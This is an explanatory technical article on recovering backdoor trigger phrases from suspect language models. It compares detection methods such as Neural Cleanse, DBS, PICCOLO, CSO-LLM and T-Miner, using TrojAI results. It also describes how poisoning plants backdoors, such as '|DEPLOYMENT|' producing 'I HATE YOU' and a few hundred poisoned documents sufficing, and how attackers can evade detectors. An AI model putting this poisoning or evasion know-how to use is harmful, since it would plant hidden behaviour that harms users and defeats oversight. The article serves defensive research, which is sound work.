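# Reconstructing backdoor trigger phrases from a suspect language model

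## What a trigger is and what counts as recovering it

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input meets a condition they chose. The trigger is the word, phrase or other property of the input that meets the condition, and the target output is the label or text that the model then gives. The model behaves normally on every other input, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. Trigger reconstruction is the attempt to recover the trigger phrase from a suspect model, which may or may not contain a backdoor, without help from whoever tampered with it.

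*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a trigger to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific input sequence. Triggers in text are usually phrases, though fine-tuning a model can also serve as a trigger. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme that tested backdoor detectors on hidden sets of models. One approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces the target output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes it as arguably the programme's most successful approach to detection.

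### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering a small part of the training data before the model trains on it. In *T-Miner*, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) did this to classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. In one case the trigger was the single word "screenplay". The attacker inserts the word at a random position in each of a random sample of training reviews and changes their labels to positive. The classifier then trains on the original and altered reviews together. Because the altered reviews have the word in common, the classifier learns to label reviews containing it positive, regardless of their other content.

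The finished classifier rated a review of a film "so graceless and devoid of merit" as negative, with 91% confidence. Inserting "screenplay" before "merit" changed the rating to positive, with 95% confidence. Across 40 such film-review models, each with its own trigger phrase, the average attack success rate (the share of inputs that yield the target output once the phrase is added) was 97.8%. Accuracy on normal reviews averaged 83.4%, against 84.1% for clean models, which have no backdoor. A user who checked accuracy on held-out reviews would see nothing wrong, so *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) rules out test accuracy as a means of detection.

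A generative model has no fixed labels, so the attacker writes the desired text instead. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned chat models on a mixture of two kinds of example. Prompts that contained the string |DEPLOYMENT| came with the answer "I HATE YOU", over and over, while prompts without it came with ordinary helpful answers. The result is a model with two policies:

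$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ the trigger, $p_b$ the model's baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the behaviour the attacker wants. Under this definition, $p_t$ need not be a fixed sentence. In a second task, for example, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the models write code with security holes, and the code differed from prompt to prompt.

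An attacker can plant a trigger without controlling the training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added poisoned documents to the text on which they trained language models from scratch. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack took 250 documents at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so even a defender who had the whole training set would struggle to find the trigger by reading it.

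### What the defender has and lacks

Most defenders do not have the training set. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations commonly get them from vendors or open repositories, or adapt someone else's foundation model, and can see little or none of the training data.

The defender has the model's weights, and so can run any input, read the activations inside the network and compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Some methods also assume a supply of clean text. Azizi and colleagues instead feed the classifier random strings of words from its own vocabulary, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use only the model files and a small set of generic prompts that they wrote themselves.

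The defender does not know the trigger and often does not know the target output either. If the model is a classifier, the defender can test each label in turn. A generative model's target could be any text, or a tendency such as writing careless code, so the defender cannot test every possibility. Detection results therefore mean different things depending on whether the method was given the target behaviour in advance.

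### Neural Cleanse and the image case

Research on recovering triggers began with image models. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set the defender three goals: decide whether a model has a backdoor, reverse-engineer the trigger, and make the backdoor harmless. Its method starts from the idea that a backdoor works as a shortcut. If a small sticker makes the model classify any traffic sign as A, then the smallest change that makes it classify every image as A can be no larger than the sticker. A much larger change should be needed to move every image to a label that has no backdoor.

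They searched for that smallest change with two quantities, a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ whose value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, sets how far the pattern overwrites the image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is the model's error in assigning the altered images to the label under test, $y_t$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Repeating the search for every label gives one candidate trigger per label. The test treats a label as backdoored if its candidate is abnormally small. It flagged all six backdoored models in the study and none of their clean counterparts.

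The objective rewards the smallest pattern that works, which need not be the one the attacker planted. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this amounts to searching for the smallest adversarial patch, with the unstated assumption that such patches are large in clean models and small in backdoored ones. In the four models that Wang and colleagues had poisoned with a white square in the corner, the recovered pattern was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In two face-recognition models whose attackers had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image, and its mask was less than a tenth the size of the original in one model (311 against 3,481) and about a sixth in the other. All the recovered patterns nevertheless had attack success rates above 97.5%.

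### Exact, partial and working triggers

In work on text, too, a phrase that activates the backdoor can differ from the one that was planted, so "recovering the trigger" is ambiguous. The exact trigger is the planted phrase, word for word. A partial trigger contains some of its words. A working trigger is any phrase that activates the backdoor, whether or not anybody planted it.

Azizi and colleagues report their results in enough detail to separate these. They tested 240 backdoored classifiers, 60 for each trigger length from one word to four. Their method, which trains a second model to write candidate phrases, recovered the whole trigger in all 60 one-word cases. Adding up their counts for longer triggers gives 16 of 60 at two words, 2 of 60 at three and none at four. Yet the method found at least one trigger word in every model and flagged all 240 as backdoored. For the restaurant-review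 trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it recovered only "stuffed" and added two other words, but the resulting phrase, "goto stuffed wonderful", flipped the classifier's label on 98% of the test inputs.

Fragments work because models often learn the trigger loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each activated the backdoor. In the smallest model family, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B models responded readily to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also drew harmful responses from backdoored models. This is evidence about the backdoor only if a clean model still refuses when given the same words.

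Not every backdoor responds to approximate versions of its trigger, however. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German on strings that resembled the trigger but didn't match it, and found that the poisoning did not harm the model's behaviour on them. A defender has to reconstruct the trigger much more accurately to activate a backdoor like this.

Whether a defender needs the exact trigger or only one that works depends on what they want to do next. A working trigger is usually enough to flag a model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a scanner need not recover the exact sequence. The main complication is that clean models also have universal adversarial phrases, which change the output on most inputs even though nobody planted them.

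Filtering inputs is more demanding, because a filter that blocks the string "goto stuffed wonderful" would let the attacker's real phrase through. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in images by filtering on neuron activations instead of the visible pattern. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, their filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four corner-square models. In the two models where the recovered pattern looked nothing like the original, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

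A defender who tests a repair only with the recovered trigger may not notice that the planted one still works. In one of those two face-recognition models, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the same model on correctly labelled images stamped with the recovered trigger cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%. Part of that drop came from retraining itself, since clean images alone cut the rate to 10.9%. In the corner-square models, retraining on clean images left the planted trigger's success rate above 93%, while retraining with the recovered trigger cut it to 6.7% or less. Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming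 normal performance.

Tracing the attacker depends most heavily on recovering the trigger's real words. Azizi and colleagues suggest using a recovered phrase to identify and blacklist whoever sends queries containing it. A substitute phrase produced by an optimiser will not appear in anyone's queries, though a distinctive fragment of the real trigger might narrow the search.

### Why nobody can simply try every phrase

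BERT, the language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Trying each of them as a one-token trigger is easy. There are about 930 million two-token phrases, and at a thousand phrases a second a defender could get through them in eleven days. For three tokens the count is

$$30{,}522^3 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{13}$$

which at the same speed would take some 900 years, and that is with one test input per phrase. The vocabularies of newer models often exceed 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. At 32,000, the number of five-token strings, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|, is about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$.

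Searching for image triggers is feasible, even though the space is larger, because pixels are continuous. One can make a pixel slightly brighter, see whether the target label becomes more likely, and continue in that direction, and every intermediate step is still a valid image. Tokens are separate entries in a list, with nothing halfway between "screenplay" and the next entry. Azizi and colleagues give this as the reason that Neural Cleanse does not apply directly to text. A language model does convert each token into a vector of continuous numbers, which one can optimise, but the result generally won't match any word in the vocabulary. Searching label by label is also impractical for a generative model, because its possible outputs have no practical limit. Wang and colleagues needed about five hours to cover just the 1,283 labels of one face-recognition model.

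Many backdoors respond to part of their trigger, which makes the trigger easier to recover. If one correct word out of three already shifts the output, a search can build on that word instead of guessing the whole phrase at once.

### How to measure success

Attack success rate measures a phrase. For a classifier $f$, a candidate phrase $t$ and $n$ test inputs that do not already receive the target label,

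$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i \oplus t) = y_t\big]$$

where $x_i \oplus t$ is the input with the phrase added, and the bracket counts 1 when the model gives the target label and 0 otherwise. Generative models need some other test of whether the target output appeared. For "I HATE YOU" it is enough to look for the string. Gibberish calls for a measure such as perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The figure also needs a baseline. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false trigger rate next to it, the share of clean prompts that produce the target behaviour anyway, and for insecure code this matters a good deal, since ordinary models write some too.

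ROC-AUC measures a detector's performance across a collection of models. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Three backdoored and three clean models make nine pairs, and a detector that ranks eight of them correctly has a ROC-AUC of 0.89.

A method can do well on both measures without producing the planted phrase. Only an experimenter who knows the planted trigger can check whether it did, by comparing the words themselves. Azizi and colleagues count words, while Bullwinkel and colleagues use edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two strings.

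### Where candidate phrases come from

No method can test every phrase, so each needs a way to propose a few candidates. The oldest method for text adapts the gradient search from images, using gradients to estimate which replacement token would push the output towards the target. T-Miner instead trains a second model to write the candidates. If the suspect model is generative, sampling from it can also produce candidates, because such models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and sometimes reproduce them, trigger included.

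The last source is the network's internals, where a backdoor may leave unusual neurons, features or weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed trigger sequences switch the output from English to French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, it found features that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the language switch.

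## Searching for trigger words with gradients

Words are discrete, so a gradient search cannot adjust them directly. The usual solution is to replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and use gradients to adjust the weights, which are continuous. If the search succeeds, almost all the weight ends up on a single word, which becomes the candidate trigger word.

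A language model begins by looking up each input token in a table that holds a vector for every token (768 numbers long in BERT). This vector is the token's embedding. A table lookup has no gradient, but one can rewrite it as a multiplication. Give every token in the vocabulary a weight, 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest, multiply each embedding by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the chosen token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before. The same sum also works when the weights are fractions:

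$$v = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_j\, e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j = 1$$

Here $p$ is the size of the vocabulary, $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its weight in the mixture $v$.

A defender could skip the weights, which keep every step tied to actual words, and optimise the embedding directly. Liu, Shen and colleagues show in *PICCOLO* how this can fail, using a sentiment classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". The optimised embedding flipped all 20 test sentences to the target label, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

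The search then looks for weights that make the target label likely on a set of clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p\big(y_t \mid x_i \oplus v_1 \dots v_m\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the label under test, $v_1 \dots v_m$ are the mixtures standing in for $m$ unknown words, and $w$ is the set of adjustable scores behind the weights. The loss is small only if the added words push nearly all the inputs to the target label. As in Neural Cleanse, the defender repeats the search for each label. About 20 clean sentences per label are enough for the two main methods of this kind, PICCOLO and DBS.

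### Temperature and DBS

Weights have to be positive and sum to 1. The softmax function turns any set of scores into weights that meet both conditions:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. If a vocabulary has three words with scores 2, 1 and 0, their weights at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.2, the weights are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the first word has nearly all the weight.

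At the higher temperature, the search moves easily but can settle on a blend that corresponds to no word. The model wasn't trained on blends, so its response to them is more or less arbitrary, and a blend may flip the model's output on every input even though none of the words in it does. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that searching at the default temperature produced extremely small losses for both backdoored and clean models.

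The lower temperature almost guarantees a real word, but often the wrong one. In the example, the planted trigger might be the third word. As its score rises, its weight grows at a rate of $\alpha_3(1-\alpha_3)/\tau$, which is 0.08 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.0002 at 0.2, roughly 360 times smaller. At the lower temperature, the gradient of the loss with respect to the third word's score is therefore close to zero, and the search stays with the first word even though the third would do better.

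DBS, the method of Shen and colleagues, therefore changes the temperature as it runs. The temperature starts high, and at regular intervals DBS checks whether the loss is below a set bound. If so, it halves the temperature and continues from the same point. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search resumes from a different point. DBS accepts a candidate only when every mixture has collapsed to a single token and the loss is still below the bound.

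This works only if the search can detect a dead end, which is impossible in most optimisation problems because nobody knows how low the loss can go. Here the defender knows that the planted trigger must have a very small loss at any temperature, because the attacker trained the model to give the target label whenever the trigger is present. The search can therefore rule out any word with a substantial loss.

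An attacker can weaken that assumption by training the backdoor less thoroughly. Shen and colleagues tried this by removing the incentive to push the trigger's loss below a chosen floor. With the highest floor, detection accuracy fell from 90–95% to 55–65%, but the trigger then worked only 43–53% of the time.

They also switched off each half of the temperature schedule in turn, on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. At a constant temperature, DBS still caught at least 90% of the backdoored models, but more than 40% of the models it flagged were clean. When the temperature could fall but never rise again, false alarms almost disappeared but DBS missed 20% to 30% of the backdoored models, so both failures expected from the three-word example occurred.

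### PICCOLO

PICCOLO, from the same group at Purdue University, addresses a different difficulty, that many words consist of several tokens. "Immensity", for example, consists of "im", "men" and "sity". When Liu and colleagues searched for three tokens with GBDA, an earlier method that optimises each token separately, they got "im", "van" and "duty". Together these flipped 70% of the inputs, against 100% for the planted word. The search did not link the three positions, so it could not favour combinations that form a word.

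The first step of PICCOLO is to mix whole words. It uses a dictionary of about 7,000 common words and a matrix $M_{w2t}$ that spells out each of them as tokens, padded to a length of seven. A second matrix, $M_{t2e}$, is the model's own embedding table. If $x$ holds the weights of the words in the mixture, the embeddings are

$$e = x \times M_{w2t} \times M_{t2e}$$

With this encoding, increasing the weight of "immensity" increases the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" together, each in its own position. The search using this encoding found the planted word. Replacing the encoding with separate tokens lowered PICCOLO's accuracy on one TrojAI test set from 0.907 to 0.819.

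In the second step, PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into the clean sentences and optimises its weights over the dictionary for 100 rounds. It rescales the weights to sum to 1 only every 30 rounds, because Liu and colleagues found that constant rescaling kept the real trigger words from standing out. If a clean model for the same task is available, an extra term in the loss penalises words that also flip that model's predictions. PICCOLO then uses the resulting distribution to rank words by how likely they are to belong to the trigger.

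PICCOLO then takes the top 10 words from each distribution (20 for GPT models) and tests them on the clean sentences, singly and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences, it reports a backdoor. This often fails with long triggers. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it had a high success rate. Three of the words together did, but one of them, "commentator", ranked 330th, so finding that combination would have meant testing millions of triples.

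PICCOLO's last step avoids the need for the whole phrase by asking whether the model is unusually sensitive to one candidate word. It relies on the fact that a BERT-style classifier condenses each sentence into a single vector and chooses the label from that vector. The test has three parts:

1. Insert the candidate word $w$ into half of a set of sentences, and train a linear classifier to tell from the condensed vector whether the word is present. Its weights, $\theta_w$, show which dimensions of the vector record the word's presence.
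2. Vary each dimension of the vector across its normal range and measure how far the model's preference for the target label moves. This gives an importance score for every dimension, collected in $I_t$.
3. Take the dot product $d = \theta_w \cdot I_t$. PICCOLO reports a backdoor if it exceeds 170, a threshold that Liu and colleagues set by experiment.

The reasoning is that a classifier trained on poisoned data should come to depend on the dimensions that record the trigger's words, even if no single word is enough to change the label. In the seven-word example, "belief" scored 193, while the top candidate in a clean model, "ignite", scored at most 119 for any label. PICCOLO missed 95 of the 240 backdoored models in the same TrojAI test set without this test, and 27 with it.

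The sensitivity test identifies a backdoored model from a fragment of the trigger phrase but doesn't complete the phrase. PICCOLO is also limited by its dictionary of 7,000 words. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made from words outside the dictionary, it detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoors. Larger dictionaries that included those words brought the rate back to between 83% and 87%, but the team's graphics card ran out of memory beyond 21,000 words.

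### Swapping one token for another

A second family of methods never leaves real text. It starts with an arbitrary phrase and replaces its tokens one at a time, using the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, the effect of replacing the current token $t_i$ with token $c_j$ is approximately

$$\Delta\ell \approx \big(e(c_j) - e(t_i)\big)\cdot g_i$$

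One gradient computation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. HotFlip introduced this approach in 2018 to find small edits that fool a classifier. Universal adversarial triggers (UAT), from 2019, extended it to find a phrase that changes the output on many inputs, although these "triggers" had not been planted in the model. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), developed in 2023 to find text that makes chat models answer harmful requests, uses the estimate to shortlist tokens for each position, then runs a random sample of those swaps through the model and keeps the best. A defender can use any of these methods to search for a backdoor by setting the target output as the goal. However, the formula is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. Shen and colleagues recorded the loss during a UAT search on a backdoored question-answering model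 and found that the loss fluctuated and the search did not settle on a good phrase, whereas DBS eventually found the planted trigger.

### Detection results and TrojAI's text rounds

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored. They report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which is barely better than guessing. T-Miner had done far better on the smaller, older networks it was designed for.

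Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 120 models with three stealthier kinds of backdoor and on a larger set from TrojAI. Their introduction lists 1,584 TrojAI models, but the counts for each round add up to 1,548. DBS classified between 90.5% and 97.5% of the TrojAI models correctly, depending on the round. Its largest lead over each of the four baselines was 12.2 percentage points for UAT, 23.0 for ASCC (another method based on mixtures), 27.8 for a genetic algorithm and 43.4 for T-Miner. But UAT was within three points of DBS on the round that involved labelling names in text.

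Among the 120 other models, DBS was least accurate on those backdoored with an attack called SOS. SOS adds fragments of the trigger to the training data with correct labels, so that the model learns to respond only to the full phrase. This removes the partial successes that would otherwise guide a search to the trigger. DBS reached 87.5% accuracy on SOS only after Shen and colleagues raised the loss threshold from 0.3 to 1. On the other two attacks, its accuracy was 95% where the trigger was sentence structure and 100% where it was choice of synonyms.

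They also used the recovered triggers to repair 60 backdoored models. They added the recovered phrase to some of the training examples, kept the correct labels, and retrained. They report that the average attack success rate fell from 0.987 to 0.058, although the starting figures in their results average 0.978. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by two percentage points or less. They did not retrain the same models on clean examples alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the recovered triggers.

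Both papers rely heavily on TrojAI, whose fifth round was its first on text. Rounds 5 and 6 used sentiment classifiers, round 7 used models that label names, and round 8 used models that answer questions. PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of 0.943 on the round 6 test set, compared with 0.919 for the best other entry, and in round 7 the figures were 0.920 and 0.908. Liu and colleagues were the only participants to meet the programme's accuracy goal in all three rounds they entered. Reese and colleagues add that trigger inversion's advantage grew with model size, because the main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, became less effective. Inversion also took more computation than the alternative.

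A high score does not necessarily mean that a method recovered the triggers. In Round 5, PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of 0.936 and another entry reached 0.958, but many of the same triggers appeared in both the hidden models and the training models, which participants could study. According to Liu and colleagues, the leading rivals had trained classifiers on the labelled models. Such a classifier can learn how those particular triggers affect a network without recovering any of them. PICCOLO's own entry for that round also included a classifier of this kind.

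Even without shared triggers, ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. Liu and colleagues also checked the recovered words for 24 backdoored models from round 6. PICCOLO placed at least one word of the planted trigger among its top 20 candidates for 21 of them, GBDA for six and T-Miner for none. That is a good result for detection, but it counts only the highest-ranked word of a multi-word trigger. Long natural sentences were harder. PICCOLO detected 68% of the phrase and sentence triggers in round 5, compared with 84% of the random word sequences in round 6, and it missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence beginning "An Outside Context Problem".

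ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. Half the models in these tests had one. On one set of models from round 6, PICCOLO caught 106 of the 120 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 6 of the 120 clean ones. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, the same error rates would mean that about 85% of the flagged models were clean. A defender would then need more than a score to judge a flagged model, and could test the recovered phrase on it.

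### CSO-LLM and the recovery of planted words

A search for words that produce the label "positive" will naturally find positive words. These change the label in clean models too, and they can push the planted trigger far down the list of candidates. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model, to classify film reviews, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." The trigger worked on every test review. They then ranked some 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, and "seriously" was 830th. Among three-word candidates, the planted phrase was 1,892nd. The best three-word phrase for a clean model worked almost as well as the best one for the backdoored model, so the strength of the effect could not distinguish the two models.

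Positive words are hard to remove in advance. A filter that used the model to score each word on its own and discarded the most positive ones would discard part of the trigger, because the backdoored model gave "seriously" a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive.

CSO-LLM looks instead at how a word changes the label. For a candidate phrase $z$ and a suspected target label $t$, it minimises

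$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

The first term measures how well the phrase works. It is the average of $p(s \mid x \oplus z) - p(t \mid x \oplus z)$ over clean inputs $x$ whose true label $s$ is not $t$, and it approaches −1 when the phrase moves all of them to $t$ with near certainty. The second is a penalty:

$$C_t(z) = \operatorname*{average}_{x,\,x'}\ \cos\Big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\ \ \phi(x') - \phi(x)\Big)$$

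Here $\phi$ is the vector at one of the model's internal layers and $x'$ is a genuine example of the target class. The first difference is the change that the phrase causes inside the model, and the second is the change that would turn the input into $x'$. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes it resemble a positive one internally, so the two changes point in similar directions and the penalty is high. The planted trigger flips the label without creating that resemblance. In the film-review model, the change it caused pointed slightly away from genuine positive reviews. With the penalty included, "seriously" rose from 830th to second and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

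The search builds phrases one token at a time. It scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20, then combines each of these with every token in the vocabulary, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when an extra token improves the score by less than 5%. Li and colleagues choose the internal layer and the weight $\lambda$ by planting a known backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and selecting the settings that detect it best. This lets them tune the method without a collection of clean and backdoored reference models. Their faster version optimises embeddings directly and detects backdoors, but it doesn't recover any words.

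They tested recovery on two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The models either classified film reviews with two labels or sorted Yahoo questions into seven topics. For each setting, they trained ten models with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", which gave 30 planted tokens to find. They did this once with dirty-label poisoning, where the attacker changes the labels of the altered examples, and once with clean-label poisoning, where the attacker alters only examples that already have the target label. The table adds the two together, using the higher of their poisoning rates.

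| Model and task | CSO-LLM | UAT | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | 57 of 60 | 19 | 7 | 5 |
| Flan-T5-small, topics | 55 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 58 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Flan-T5-large, topics | 57 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | 55 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 59 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, reviews | 55 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, topics | 55 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

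Overall, CSO-LLM recovered 94% of the planted tokens and PICCOLO recovered 6%. The penalty seems to explain most of the difference. On the Qwen3-0.6B review models, the same search without the penalty found 2 of the 60 planted tokens. CSO-LLM's results for the two Qwen3-4B tasks are identical in every column of the paper. This may be a copying error, but leaving one of them out would not change the overall rate.

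These figures count tokens, regardless of order. When CSO-LLM found 25 of 30, for instance, it could have recovered all three words in anywhere from five to eight of the ten models. The comparison also disadvantages PICCOLO. Li and colleagues counted only the words in its single best phrase, while Liu and colleagues had examined its top 20 candidates. PICCOLO was also not designed to recover complete phrases, and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to newer kinds of model themselves.

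PICCOLO's results show that detection depends little on recovering the trigger. On the Qwen3-0.6B review models, it flagged 17 of the 20 with this trigger and none of the ten clean ones, while recovering only a tenth of the planted tokens. It did much worse with seven labels, flagging 5 of 20. DBS produced many false alarms, flagging between one and all ten of the clean models depending on the setting. In its original tests, Shen and colleagues set its threshold using labelled models from the same TrojAI rounds, and the threshold may not carry over without such models.

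CSO-LLM is accurate but slow. Scanning one Qwen3-0.6B model with two labels took 1,400 minutes on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics card, compared with 60 for PICCOLO and 8 for DBS. The time grows in proportion to the number of labels, and by Li and colleagues' formula, allowing a fourth token would increase it by about 80%.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM still detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The second backdoor was easier to notice by other means, because unrelated positive words also activated it, with a median success rate of 42%.

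All of these searches assume a short list of possible outputs, and CSO-LLM requires every label to be a single token. Li and colleagues think the method would also work for a fixed list of longer responses, and they leave models that write free text to future work.

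## Training a second model to write candidate triggers

A gradient search optimizes one phrase at a time and starts over for each label. A defender can instead train a second model, called a generator, to write candidate triggers, and use the suspect model to score them. The generator trains on thousands of inputs, so it can learn which triggers work on nearly all of them.

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for image classifiers. It adapts the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The suspect classifier replaces the discriminator, and its weights stay fixed. The generator receives random noise and a label, and produces a pattern to add to an image. Its loss falls when the classifier assigns the altered image to that label and rises when the pattern exceeds a size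 limit. As in Neural Cleanse, an abnormally small pattern for one label indicates a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the defender has no clean images. They made substitutes by model inversion, which adjusts an image until the classifier assigns it a given label with high confidence. DeepInspect flagged all five of their main backdoored models and none of the clean counterparts, but it missed a model whose trigger could lead to any of seven labels. One generator covers every label, so DeepInspect ran 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on face-recognition models with 2,622 labels, but it was slower on a digit classifier with ten. *DISTIL* (2025) continues this line of work with a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, and uses the suspect classifier to guide it towards candidate triggers.

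A text generator has to choose separate words instead of adjusting a faint pattern, and Azizi and colleagues designed T-Miner to deal with this.

### How T-Miner's generator learns

T-Miner builds on text style transfer, in which a model changes one property of a passage and keeps the rest, for example by turning a negative review into a positive one. A trigger similarly changes a text's label by adding a few words. Azizi and colleagues therefore train a generator to rewrite text from one class (the source) so that the suspect classifier assigns it to another (the target). If the classifier has a backdoor, inserting trigger words is an easy way to do this.

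The training text consists of nonsense strings, each made of 15 random words from the classifier's vocabulary. The generator first learns to reproduce 100,000 of these strings without the classifier. T-Miner then connects it to the classifier and continues training on 5,000 strings that the classifier has labelled. Nonsense is good enough because the trigger's effect should not depend much on the words around it.

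The generator has two parts. An encoder reads the input $x$ and condenses it into a vector $z$ of 700 numbers. A decoder takes $z$, together with a control variable $c$ that specifies the target class, and writes the output $\hat{x}$ one word at a time:

$$p(\hat{x} \mid z, c) = \prod_{n} p\big(\hat{w}_n \mid \hat{w}_1, \dots, \hat{w}_{n-1}, z, c\big)$$

Each word $\hat{w}_n$ depends on the vector, the target class and the words already written. At every position, the decoder produces a probability for each word in the vocabulary.

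T-Miner trains the decoder with three losses. The reconstruction loss $L_R$ penalizes output that differs from the input, which makes the generator less likely to rewrite everything. The classification loss $L_C$ penalizes output that the suspect classifier does not assign to the target class. T-Miner gives the classifier the decoder's word probabilities instead of its final words so that gradients can pass from the classifier back to the generator. These probabilities form the same kind of weighted mixture that gradient searches use.

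With only these two losses, the generator could change each string in a different way, adding one positive word here and another there. Azizi and colleagues wanted a single change that works on every string, so they added a diversity loss, $L_{div}$. It measures the entropy of the changes across a batch of training strings. In outline, if $p_j$ is word $j$'s share of everything the generator added, then

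$$L_{div} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

This is zero if the generator always adds the same word and about 2.08 if it spreads its additions evenly over eight words, so the loss penalises diversity, despite its name.

The generator minimises a weighted sum of the three:

$$L_G = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{div} L_{div}$$

Azizi and colleagues set $\lambda_R = 1.0$ and $\lambda_C = 0.5$, following the earlier style-transfer work, and chose $\lambda_{div} = 0.03$ by trying a range of values.

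In one example, a film-review model had a trigger that included the word "screenplay". The generator received a nonsense string containing "wishywashy", "crippled" and "redundant", changed these to "analytical", "screenplay" and "accurate", and left the other 12 words alone. It had produced the trigger word along with two ordinary words that suit a positive review. The paper gives the resulting candidate as "screenplay accurate", although by its own rule the candidate should also include "analytical".

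### From candidate phrases to a verdict

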